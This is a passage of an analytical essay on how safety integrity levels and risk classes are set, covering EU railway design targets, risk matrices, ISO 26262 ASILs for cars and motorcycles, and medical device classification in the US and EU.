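Differences like these make it harder for one country to accept equipment that another has approved. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group had warned that each nation was drawing up its own risk analysis, which might jeopardise interoperability, the ability of trains to run across borders.

In October 2007, before the EU had a rule, Jens Braband of Siemens presented a single risk acceptance criterion for technical systems. UNIFE, the association of European railway manufacturers, had already formally agreed to it. In *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways*, Braband (2007) defended the criterion on technical, normative, economic and legal grounds. The EU's rail agency was then preparing a common method of risk assessment, based on methods that member states already used, and the Commission adopted this method as a regulation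 in April 2009.

The European Commission's regulation (2009) sets one numerical limit. If the failure of a function could directly cause a catastrophe, the risk does not have to be reduced further once the failure rate is at or below 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The regulation also left room for the national principles. The European Railway Agency's *Common Safety Method (CSM) on risk evaluation and assessment* (2009) lists three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, in no order of priority: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, and estimating the risk explicitly. The comparison requires "at least the same safety level", which is very close to the French principle. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies only to explicit estimates. Member states could set a stricter limit through a national rule, and a supplier could use a looser one if it showed that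 the country's existing level of safety would be maintained.

In October 2010 the Commission asked the agency to add criteria for less severe accidents "if feasible" (European Commission, 2013). A position paper, *Risk Acceptance Criteria within the Common Safety Methods* (2011), commented on the second version of the proposed criteria, and *Impact assessment of the risk acceptance criteria for technical systems (RAC-TS)* (Shaha, Geisler and colleagues, 2012) examined the plan's effects. Regulation 402/2013 nevertheless kept the single criterion. The agency first had to check that new criteria would at least maintain the current level of safety, and this took much longer than the Commission had expected.

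By June 2013 a draft with three targets was in circulation, and the final text of 2015 kept two:

| Failures per operating hour | Draft of 2013 | Regulation 2015/1136 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Accident affecting a group, with deaths, severe injuries or major environmental damage | Accident typically affecting a large number of people, with multiple deaths |
| 10⁻⁷ | Accident affecting one person, with death or severe injury | Accident typically affecting a very small number of people, with at least one death |
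| 10⁻⁵ | Accident with light injuries | No target |

Under the narrower final definitions, severe injuries and environmental damage no longer trigger a target by themselves, so a failure that could severely injure several passengers without killing any fits neither category. The recitals do not explain the change. One plausible reason is that people would argue less about the number of deaths than about how severe an injury is.

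A fixed number also fits badly with ALARP, because a railway that has reached it may still have a cheap safety measure available. Safety specialists who discussed the draft on a mailing list had other objections. Javier Echarte of Altran Spain thought the "old paradigm" of 10⁻⁹ made no sense and preferred a proper risk matrix. Writing from Airbus in a personal capacity, Grazebrook argued in *Who applies risk acceptance principles* (2013) that the number of copies should count. A rate that is fine for one national signalling function may be far too high for something installed in every carriage. For example, if a network has 10,000 switches and each gives a dangerous false reading at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the network will get one about every eleven years.

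The final wording limits how the numbers may be used. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) renames the "risk acceptance criteria" as "harmonised design targets", to distinguish them from the acceptance of operational risks and of the railway's overall risk. They apply to electronic systems but not to purely mechanical ones, and they may not be used as targets for a country's whole railway. A company that meets the number must also control systematic failures to a matching standard and pass on the conditions for safe installation. Jovicic (2017), in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*, adds that using the targets is not mandatory and that an overall criterion for the railway is currently impossible because the railway is too complex and varied. Grazebrook's objection therefore still applies,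 since no harmonised figure limits the total risk from all copies of a system.

Manufacturers gain easier approval abroad, because the two figures are the most demanding targets that a country can normally require of a system approved elsewhere in the EU. The 2009 exceptions still apply, and a company may also use a weaker target if other safeguards compensate for it.

The target for catastrophic accidents is a hundred times lower than the target for critical ones, so the two permit the same expected number of deaths only if a catastrophe kills a hundred times as many people as a critical accident. The regulation is therefore about twenty times stricter per death for a crash that kills five people than for an accident that kills one.

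The figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is also on the boundary between two levels in the SIL table. Taken literally, the table puts it in SIL 2, as the lowest value in that band, but *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, treats a tolerable rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ as SIL 3.

### Faults in matrices and graphs

Most teams use a risk matrix, a risk graph or a scoring scheme instead of calculating every rate from scratch. Braband thought these methods often lacked justification, and in *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation* (2012) was most critical of "risk priority numbers", the scores engineers use to rank failures. Two scenarios with the same score may differ in risk by orders of magnitude, and two with similar risks may get different scores.

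The paper also lists several faults of matrices. Teams need to calibrate a matrix for its use, but they often borrow one without doing so. Users can misjudge vague classes because they may not know, for example, whether "frequency" means that of the hazard or that of the accident, which can be much rarer. A plain matrix doesn't account for other safeguards, such as an alert driver. The result also depends on the level of detail at which a team applies the matrix. If a matrix tolerates one failure in a thousand years, it tolerates ten times as many once a team splits the function into ten parts and assesses each separately.

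Braband wanted to keep using matrices. A 2011 German pre-standard, DIN V VDE V 0831-101, had set out 28 requirements for such methods, including calibration against an accepted criterion, conservative estimates, and results that change only slightly when the inputs change slightly. Braband cited two dissertations, by Bepperling and by Milius, that had formally validated methods of this type, one of them a risk graph. Braband then proposed a new matrix built to meet the requirements.

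Each step in this matrix is a factor of √10, about 3.2, so two steps make one SIL. The matrix starts from the EU's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents with multiple deaths. A team then adds points for other safeguards, and each point relaxes the target by one step. Equipment that monitors a switch on a high-speed line, for example, starts at 10⁻⁹ per hour. Braband gives it one point because a driver may sometimes be able to react, and a wrongly reported switch may happen to lie in the right direction anyway. That point relaxes the target to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

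Some of the points are generous. A well-practised human action, in good working conditions and at an ideal level of stress, earns six points, or a factor of 1,000, which would take a function from SIL 4 to SIL 1. Braband requires that staff have no conflicting goals such as punctuality, deducts points when safeguards depend on each other, and regards the scores as conservative. But he designed the method himself and checked it against the requirements it was designed to meet. Accident data would be a harder test, and the paper offers only a few worked examples.

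The EU did not simply adopt the targets that industry's best-known expert had suggested. For a typical accident with a single death, Braband's starting figure in the matrix is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Three years later, the regulation set the target at 10⁻⁷, which is ten times more lenient.

### From SIL 0 to basic integrity

The SIL table stops at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, but many railway functions allow a higher failure rate. Engineers used to call these functions "SIL 0". The British list of 2005 used this label for the function that tells a driver that a route is unsuitable for the train. It set a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in about fourteen months, because existing operating procedures already controlled the hazard.

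The label was ambiguous because some people used it for functions that don't affect safety, such as passenger information, and others used it for functions that affect it slightly. The driver's warning belongs to the second group, and it would matter much more to safety if the railway relaxed the procedures.

The 2017 revision of EN 50126 replaced "SIL 0" with "basic integrity", and the 2018 revision of EN 50129 did the same. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018) adopted the latter for the Netherlands. Basic integrity covers both safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher and functions that are not safety-related, so the new name did not separate the two groups. It did remove the zero, which was easy to read as meaning that nothing was required. The software standard still sets some requirements for basic integrity.

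## Using judged categories instead of failure rates: cars

Europe's railways start with a tolerable rate of harm, though that rate is debatable, and derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from it. Carmakers have no agreed rate to start from, so they judge what a failure would do to the people in and around the car. Under the British guidelines of 1994, they judged only how well the occupants could still control the car after a failure.

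### A scale with no numbers

The guidelines came from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), a consortium funded jointly by the British government and industry. ISO's *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software* (2000) reproduces them and lists the eight companies in control: Ford, Jaguar, Rover, Lotus Engineering, and the suppliers AB Automotive Electronics, AP Borg & Beck, Delco Electronics and Lucas Electronics. Redmill prints their scale:

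| Level | How likely the failure may be | Effect of the failure on control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reasonably possible | Nuisance only |
| 1 | Unlikely | Distracting |
| 2 | Remote | Debilitating |
| 3 | Very remote | Difficult to control |
| 4 | Extremely improbable | Uncontrollable |

Developers had to find the worst effect that a failure could have on control of the car. Redmill explains that the loss of control is easier to predict than the accident that might follow, which is a matter of speculation. MISRA also pointed out that car drivers get little or no training compared with other users of computer-based products, so car software has to fail in ways that ordinary people can handle.

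MISRA expressed the failure rates in words because it recognised that nobody can measure very low software failure rates with confidence. The scale also leaves out how often a dangerous situation arises. A failure that makes a car uncontrollable gets level 4 even if it can only happen on a mountain pass in winter.

The guidelines were voluntary, but companies used them. Ward and Kendall (2000), in *Automotive Software Engineering Using the MISRA Guidelines*, describe a British carmaker applying them to an electronic system it bought from an American supplier. In November 2000 ISO adopted the guidelines as a technical report. Adoption in that form needed only a simple majority of the committee's participating members, whereas a full standard needed 75 per cent of the votes cast. A technical report is purely informative, so the industry still had no standard of its own.

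### From a German draft to ISO 26262

The push for a functional safety standard for cars came from Germany, where IEC 61508 became a national standard in 2001. Ross (2016) recalls in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* that the carmakers' association VDA and the association of technical inspection bodies exchanged letters about it. This led to AK16, a working group of carmakers and suppliers. Ross joined it in 2004, when he moved to the supplier Continental Teves. That same year, German experts sketched the first structure of what became ISO 26262 and contacted committees abroad. They worked out concrete parameters with the French in particular.

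WG16, the working group of ISO's road vehicles committee TC 22, first met in Berlin over three days in the autumn of 2005. (Ross's book gives the year as 2015, evidently a mistake, since the standard came out in November 2011.) France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and others came from countries including Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain. People still called the text the "FAKRA-Norm", after the German body to which AK16 belonged. Ross's foreword lists the delegations by country and names no convenor, so it does not show which companies argued for which parameters. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* says that safety experts at carmakers such as Jaguar Land Rover contributed significantly, and that no government had demanded the standard.

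Governments had some involvement, though. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) had studied safety standards for electronic control systems since the 1990s on a commission from the transport ministry, according to its *Joint research activity for ISO 26262*. It joined a Japanese working group on functional safety in 2005.

The second edition, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) still covers only hazards that arise from malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from systems that are working as designed. A third edition is under way, and DIN's *Road vehicles* lists a working draft of Part 3, begun in October 2024 under a successor group, WG 8 of subcommittee 32. The draft has a new title, "Product development at the item level", and the classes can still change.

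### Three judgements

ISO 26262 kept MISRA's control criterion and added two more, how badly people could be hurt and how often they are in a situation where the failure matters. The definitions below follow *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017). The time-based exposure bands come from the informative annex of ISO 26262.

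| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E), by frequency | Exposure (E), by share of driving time | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | None given | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | None given | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | Under 1% | At least 90% can |
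| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | | Almost every drive | Over 10% | |

Controllability covers other people as well as the driver. If a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind may be the one who has to react.

The percentages are more precise than the frequency bands, but someone still has to estimate them for a car that does not exist yet. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) asks whether a "great majority" of drivers means 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and which frequency band covers a situation that occurs six times a year.

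Krisper's more serious complaint is that a team can measure exposure in two ways and get different answers. Suppose that a driver backs out of a parking space at the start of almost every trip, which takes ten seconds of a half-hour drive. The exposure is E4 by frequency but E2 by share of time, which is about 0.6 per cent. Share of time is the relevant measure if a fault strikes at a random moment, while frequency is relevant if the fault lies dormant until the driver selects reverse. But the team chooses between them in the concept phase, when it may not know how the system will fail.

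### The table and the sum behind it

The three classes lead to an ASIL through a table with 36 entries. Each cell below gives the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the ASIL can be found by adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total gives QM, as does any combination containing a zero. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half give QM and only one gives D.

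Krisper objects to adding class numbers because they are only ranks, and adding ranks means nothing. This objection is too harsh where each class is about ten times the one before, because adding the class numbers then amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as with logarithms. Controllability works this way, since the share of people who cannot avoid the harm goes from under 1 per cent to under 10 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Exposure does too when measured by share of time, but it fits badly when measured by frequency, because "once a month" and "almost every drive" can differ by a factor of 30 or more. Severity has no such basis, because the definitions don't make a death ten times as bad as a severe injury.

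The reason for starting at 7 is also unclear. Ross mentions the work with France on the parameters but does not explain the choice of 7. Starting at 6 would have meant either a fifth level or the same four levels with more functions in each.

Consider a car that brakes hard by itself on a motorway. A collision at that speed can kill, so severity is S3. Assume that the average driver spends 11 per cent of driving time on motorways, which is E4, and that 89 per cent of the drivers behind could avoid a crash, which is C3:

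3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D

Now suppose that better data put motorway driving at 9 per cent of the time and the share of drivers who could avoid a crash at 91 per cent. Exposure drops to E3 and controllability to C2:

3 + 3 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B

If the chance that a car is on a motorway and the chance that the driver behind cannot avoid it both fall from 11 to 9 per cent, the combined chance falls from about 1.2 per cent (0.11 × 0.11) to 0.8 per cent (0.09 × 0.09). The risk is only a third lower, but the ASIL drops two levels. Two hazards with the same severity can also both be ASIL D when one is a hundred times as risky as the other, because E4 covers 10 to 100 per cent of driving time and C3 covers 10 to 100 per cent of people failing to avoid the harm.

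A team can also lower the ASIL by describing the situation in more detail. If motorway driving takes 15 per cent of the time, it is E4. Motorway driving in rain might take 3 per cent, which is E3, and with a lorry close behind as well, 0.5 per cent, which is E2. With S3 and C3 throughout, the same fault in the same car goes from ASIL D to C to B. Dividing the road into more situations therefore makes each requirement weaker, whereas dividing the dangers into more hazards on the railways made each requirement stricter. Under ISO 26262, teams must not let the detail of their list lower an ASIL inappropriately, but the standard cannot specify the right amount of detail.

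Krisper estimates, without citing data, that lowering a rating from ASIL D to ASIL C halves the effort of developing a product. Khastgir and colleagues write that the incentive to cut costs can make ratings inconsistent.

### Splitting a level in two

A team that ends up at ASIL D may find it very hard to meet the requirements with a single component. ISO 26262 then allows decomposition, in which two redundant elements share a requirement and each gets a lower ASIL. One computer might calculate how hard to brake, for example, while a second one cuts off any braking that the situation does not justify. The permitted splits are:

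| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

This also works by addition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the parts always add up to the original level.

The two elements must be independent enough that no single cause can disable both. The sum is then reasonable for random failures, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. That reasoning does not apply to software, where a mistake in a shared specification can make both elements fail, as it can with paired shutdown systems in a chemical plant.

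Redmill notes that the British defence standard of 1996 let designers build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components, joined by a "combinator" that was itself SIL 4. For its own top level, ISO 26262 accepts two components that are each two levels lower. The levels of the two standards are not equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but the car standard seems to allow a larger reduction in level for redundancy.

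The discount does not extend to random hardware failures. After a split, the function as a whole must still meet the hardware targets of its original ASIL:

| ASIL | Random failures that defeat the safety goal, per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | At least 99% | At least 90% |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ | At least 90% | At least 60% |
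| A | No target | No target | No target |

The single-point metric measures how much of the hardware's failure rate is harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. All these targets are recommendations for ASIL B.

The car standard uses failure rates only after the ASIL has been chosen. The rates do not follow the tenfold steps that the sum suggests, since ASILs B and C have the same rate. They are one possible source for a target, but a company may instead derive its target from field data or from an analysis of a similar, trusted design. According to a note in the standard, the figures have no absolute significance and serve to compare new designs with existing ones.

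The committee therefore did not calibrate these figures to a tolerable number of deaths. It probably took 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ from IEC 61508, where they are also boundaries in the SIL table. The figures look less strict when multiplied by the number of cars on the road. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, with one ASIL D function exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, would have a total of three dangerous failures a year.

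### One step down for motorcycles

The first edition of ISO 26262 left out motorcycles. ISO published a separate specification for them, *Motorcycles — Functional safety* (2015), and then covered them in Part 12 of the second edition. A team rates severity, exposure and controllability as it would for a car, but the result is a motorcycle safety integrity level (MSIL). In Automotive IQ's *Q&A*, Thomas Maier-Komor of BMW, who heads the German delegation to Part 12, explains that the team then lowers the level by one to get the ASIL. MSIL A becomes QM and MSIL D becomes ASIL C, so a motorcycle function never reaches ASIL D by this route, even if its failure could easily kill the rider.

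Takahashi, Nakamura and Hasegawa proposed the one-step gap in an earlier study without testing whether it was valid. They later argued for it in *Examination of the Validity of Connections between MSILs and ASILs* (2016). They assumed that people who ride or drive accept the existing accident toll as the upper limit of tolerable risk, in return for economy, convenience and pleasure. They used recent accident figures to calculate how much more risk riders accept than drivers do. This difference balanced the difference between the levels, which they measured by the targets for random hardware failures.

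This argument has several weaknesses. The hardware target for D is ten times stricter than the target for C, but the targets for C and B are the same, so lowering every rating by one level does not change the risk by a uniform amount. Riders may also accept the danger of their own mistakes and other people's without accepting a less dependable brake controller. Pedestrians share the risk but get none of the pleasure of riding. Applied consistently, the principle would also require the least safety work from the makers of the most dangerous vehicles.

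The motorcycle committee gave different reasons. A draft technical report from ISO (2023) argues that motorcycling relies more on other measures to reduce risk, such as rider training, helmets and road design. It adds that development processes and technical solutions differ from those in the car industry, and that the gap between MSIL and ASIL exists "to accommodate worldwide capability". The committee thus set the requirement partly by what manufacturers around the world could do, much as the British railway engineers had settled on 10⁻⁹ because nobody could achieve better.

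Lowering the level because of helmets and training risks double counting. If a team has already assumed a helmet when rating severity and a trained rider when rating controllability, lowering the level gives credit for both a second time. ISO does not publish national bodies' comments on drafts, so it is unknown whether any of them raised this.

The motorcycle industry has expert riders judge controllability instead of ordinary ones, because an ordinary rider could fall during a test. Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2016), in *Construction of an ISO 26262 C Class Evaluation Method for Motorcycles*, consider experts suitable because they ride safely and assess motorcycles consistently. The experts still have to imagine how a less skilled rider would cope. An earlier study, *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015), tested a method intended to give the same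 class whoever was riding, using three hazardous events in real vehicles. Exposure is no easier to judge, and Maier-Komor names reliable statistics on it as one of the big challenges.

ISO (2022) counted 123 differences between Part 12 and the corresponding parts for other vehicles. Of these, 72 concern hazard analysis and risk assessment.

### Whether analysts agree

A scheme built on judgement should at least give similar results when different people use it. Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with 12 participants, mostly from suppliers, in Europe and North America. Eight of them were especially well qualified, as functional safety specialists who had taken part in the international committee's discussions of ISO 26262.

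The participants worked in three groups of four. They graded two failures of a driverless pod, a small vehicle with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. They worked in four 25-minute rounds, and the organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third. For the last two rounds, each group received rules for converting quantities such as speed and distance into severity and controllability classes.

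| Round | Rules supplied | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two steps apart | Three different levels, up to two steps apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough for a pod that runs into pedestrians, while the other two chose ASIL C. The rules did not help at first. The groups agreed on the second failure only in round 4, when all three arrived at ASIL A, and the agreement was partly accidental. Two groups had rated severity S1 and the third S2. Since the classes have to add up to 7 for ASIL A, the third group must have rated exposure or controllability lower than the others did, and the two disagreements cancelled out.

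Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied a great deal. Controllability ratings varied more once the groups had rules for them. The organisers blamed the shortened rules, which left out details such as the type of collision, so the experts made their own assumptions. Some of the results were also odd: under the rules, a pod at 11 to 16 km/h in several cases counted as easier to control than a slower one. The organisers had told participants not to question the rules' validity.

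The workshop shows that people can reach different answers even when they have experience with the standard and with the committee's own discussions. It doesn't show how often carmakers disagree about ordinary brakes, because it involved only twelve people and one unusual vehicle, a pod without a driver. Such a pod is hard to rate on a scale based on what drivers can do, and real teams have more than 25 minutes and much more information.

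Agreement appears much higher in the newer *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about unintended drive force or torque. Two functional safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest. However, they were reviewing analyses that certified engineers had already made, and they had first trained together on definitions and difficult examples. The 90 per cent also covers descriptions of hazards, not only ratings. It probably shows how well people agree after learning a common set of conventions, which the participants in the pod workshop did not have.

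Wu and colleagues tested nine AI models on the cases and scored them by macro-F1, which gives each ASIL equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.261. The models described hazards plausibly but rated them poorly, especially for controllability. They did worse when asked to write out their reasoning, assigning QM to 41 per cent of the cases that engineers had graded A, B or C, up from 15 per cent. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are dated. The tendency to underrate hazards matters more than the scores, because ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for a hazard graded QM.

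### Catalogues, rules and simulators

Khastgir and colleagues consider it impractical to have a second team repeat every analysis, given the industry's deadlines and costs. Industry bodies have instead tried to set some of the ratings in advance.

SAE issued its recommended practice on motion-control systems, J2980, in May 2015 and revised it in April 2018. It covers only collisions, and only passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The committee chose motion control because its hazards generally have the highest ASILs. According to Khastgir and colleagues, the 2015 edition had one table that derived severity from speed and type of collision, and gave no guidance on exposure or controllability.

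The German carmakers' association VDA publishes tables of suitable exposure classes for a wide range of driving situations. An engineer can look up a situation instead of guessing, and two companies that use the same table will agree on its class. This leaves controllability as the judgement with the least support, even though the industry once based its whole scale on it.

Researchers have tried to depend less on individual experts. Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, replaced the usual brainstorming with a structured model of the system and its hazards. Sini and Violante (2020), in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, used a driving simulator. They switched off an automatic emergency brake without warning the simulated driver, who never brakes, and recorded the speed difference at impact and the time available before it. Repeating the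 simulation gives the same figures. But Sini and Violante still needed tables to turn speeds and times into classes, and they adapted these from earlier work, including that of Khastgir and colleagues, so the method still relied on judgement in setting the tables rather than in each analysis.

That may still be an improvement, since outsiders can inspect a table and correct it, but a table does not make the ratings right. Khastgir and colleagues cite earlier research on risk analysis which found that prescribing a method makes results more alike without making them more accurate. If a shared catalogue puts a situation one class too low, every company that uses it will make the same mistake. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) recommends that analysts choose the pessimistic classification, because raters disagree even when the data are well tabulated.

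## Classing products by rule and by expert panel: medical devices

Carmakers' analysts grade one function at a time and often disagree. Medical device regulators classify whole products and leave little of the decision to individual analysts. In the United States, expert panels sorted existing types of device into three classes. In the EU, the legislature wrote classification rules based on features such as how long a device stays in the body, and each manufacturer applies the rules to its own product.

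### Three American classes

In October 1969 President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards for medical devices and for official clearance of some devices before sale. The health department set up a committee under Theodore Cooper, who ran the government's heart and lung research institute. According to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chronology, the Cooper Committee attributed 10,000 injuries, more than 700 of them fatal, to therapeutic devices. It wanted the government to list and classify every device on the market.

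The committee's report of September 1970 proposed three classes, based on how much regulation each device needed (Institute of Medicine, *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976*, 2010). General rules would be enough for the first class, the second would also have to meet standards, and the third would need clearance before sale.

Congress took six years to act. The first House bills, in 1970 and 1971, would have put everything "generally recognised as safe and effective" in class I. Food and drug laws already used this wording, and it worried people because companies had marketed their products as safe and left the FDA to challenge them afterwards. Reports of injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, then increased the pressure for a law, and the Medical Device Amendments took effect on 28 May 1976.

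The law kept the three classes, now defined by the controls that give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices need general controls, such as honest labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, originally performance standards. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to show the FDA that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. A device's class therefore depends on how much is known about it as well as how dangerous it is. The FDA can put a risky device in class II if it knows which controls will keep the device safe enough. A promising device can be in class III because nobody has followed the patients for long enough.

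For devices already on sale in 1976, an expert panel recommends a class, the FDA publishes the recommendation with a proposed rule, and after public comment it issues the final rule. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) points out that the panels considered the risks of each type of device without evaluating the safety or effectiveness of any individual product. This approach later had important consequences, but it was the only practical way to get through the backlog (a single proposed rule of 1982 classified 77 orthopaedic devices).

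New types of device go into class III automatically. A manufacturer can avoid premarket approval by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate, that does not require premarket approval. This is the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law.

### Class III on paper

Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup, are an example of a product that was in the top class for decades without that class's review. The panel had recommended class III. According to the *Basis for Petition* from the Orthopedic Surgical Manufacturers Association (OSMA), the FDA's 1982 proposal cited a lack of clinical experience and data. The final rule followed in September 1987.

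That rule set no deadline for manufacturers to apply for premarket approval. Until the FDA set one, the old metal hips were class III devices that did not require premarket approval, so they could serve as predicates. A company with a new metal hip only had to show that the hip was equivalent to a model from before 1976. OSMA's *Regulatory History of Devices* adds that the FDA also told applicants they would need data from a clinical trial of their device or a similar one.

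In January 1989 the FDA gave notice that it intended to require premarket approval, and in 1994 it put metal-on-metal hips on a list of high priorities, but neither step produced a deadline. In September 2000 OSMA asked the FDA to move the hips down to class II instead.

An expert panel discussed the petition in public on 8 August 2001 and voted five to two against it. The panel wanted more patients followed for longer, and laboratory tests at awkward angles and high loads. It was also concerned about wear, because metal hips shed much smaller particles than other hips do and nobody knew what those particles did in the body. The FDA agreed and denied the petition in *Orthopedic Devices; Denial of Request for Change in Classification of Hip Joint* (2002).

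This is a model of how to decide a tier in public. The evidence had to be scientifically valid and available to everyone, which excluded trade secrets, and the vote and the reasons are on record. The panel concluded that premarket approval was necessary, but the FDA wrote only that it "may" start the procedure to require it. Nothing changed for patients, as the hips stayed on sale through the equivalence route. OSMA tried again in 2005 with longer-term data and reports from two paid consultants.

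Another weakness of equivalence is that small changes can add up when companies use it repeatedly. Suppose that each new model has a cup 5 per cent shallower than its predicate. Nobody would object to any single step, but after ten steps the cup would be 40 per cent shallower (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) than that of the first model, which may never have had a review of its own.

Researchers traced such a chain for the ASR hip, which its maker DePuy recalled in 2010. According to Medtech Insight's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*, they argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that flaws in the 510(k) process had kept the FDA from noticing how often patients with metal-on-metal hips needed a second operation. By then, national registries had shown that these operations were much more common than expected.

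Hips were one of several such cases. The audit office of Congress found that the FDA did not put all class III devices through its most stringent review, and recommended that it do so (GAO, 2009). Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls* reported that by April 2011 the FDA had not acted on 26 types of class III device, and had cleared about 67 more applications for such high-risk devices, including automated defibrillators, since the 2009 report.

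The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation as well as it could. In July 2011 the institute recommended replacing it with a new framework, a conclusion that The National Law Review called controversial. If the panels of the 1970s never checked whether individual products were safe, equivalence to one of those products is not evidence of safety. The strongest argument for keeping the process is practical, since thousands of ordinary devices reach the market this way and most are small variations on things doctors have used for years.

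The FDA kept the equivalence route but changed how it ran it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) mentions internal reviews, various changes and plans for a new national system for evaluating health technology. The FDA also required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips, as it had announced in 1989. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, it proposed the requirement in January 2013, issued the order in February 2016 and made it effective that May, when the hips had been in class III for almost 29 years.

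### Rules that manufacturers apply themselves

The EU classed devices by rule instead of convening panels to go through the market type by type. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC* (1993) contained 18 classification rules in an annex. The rules depend on whether a device enters the body, how long it stays there, which organs it touches and whether it has a power source. The manufacturer works through them, and if several apply, the strictest one determines the device's class.

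| | What had to happen before sale under the directive |
|---|---|
| Class I | The manufacturer usually declared conformity itself |
| Class IIa | A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government, checked production or the quality system |
| Class IIb | A notified body checked more, but under the full quality assurance route it only spot-checked designs |
| Class III | Under the same route, a notified body examined the design dossier of each product |

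A hip implant, for example, stays in the body for more than 30 days, so the rule for long-term implants put it in class IIb. A long-term implant that touched the heart or the central nervous system would have been class III, and one placed in a tooth would have been class IIa. No one has to estimate a failure rate or imagine an accident, and two companies with the same product should get the same answer. The European Commission published guidance where the rules were unclear, but its *Classification of medical devices* (2010) warns that the guidance is not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

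The drawback of this simplicity is that the rules grade devices by features that usually accompany danger, rather than by the danger itself. How long an implant stays in the body, for example, has little to do with how often it breaks. Article 13 of the directive therefore let a member state send the Commission a "duly substantiated" request to move a device or a family of devices out of the class the rules gave it. The Commission would draft a measure, and a committee of member states would vote on it.

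### Breast implants

The first important use of the override began in 1998, when women with silicone implants petitioned the European Parliament, which commissioned a study. According to the European Commission's *Community and National Measures in Relation to Breast Implants* (2001), the study found no scientific evidence that the implants caused disease. It did find that silicone seeped through intact shells, scar tissue hardened around the implants, and shells ruptured, mainly because of the implants' design.

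The Commission described a broad consensus for keeping the existing law and adding specific measures. In November 2001 it promised to put breast implants in class III, so that a notified body would have to approve the technical file. France and Britain formally requested the reclassification. The British regulator later said it had "pushed strongly" for the changes (Frith, 2003, *Breast implants get 'high-risk' status to improve safety*). Britain had already banned implants filled with soya oil and hydrogel after hundreds of women suffered serious harm.

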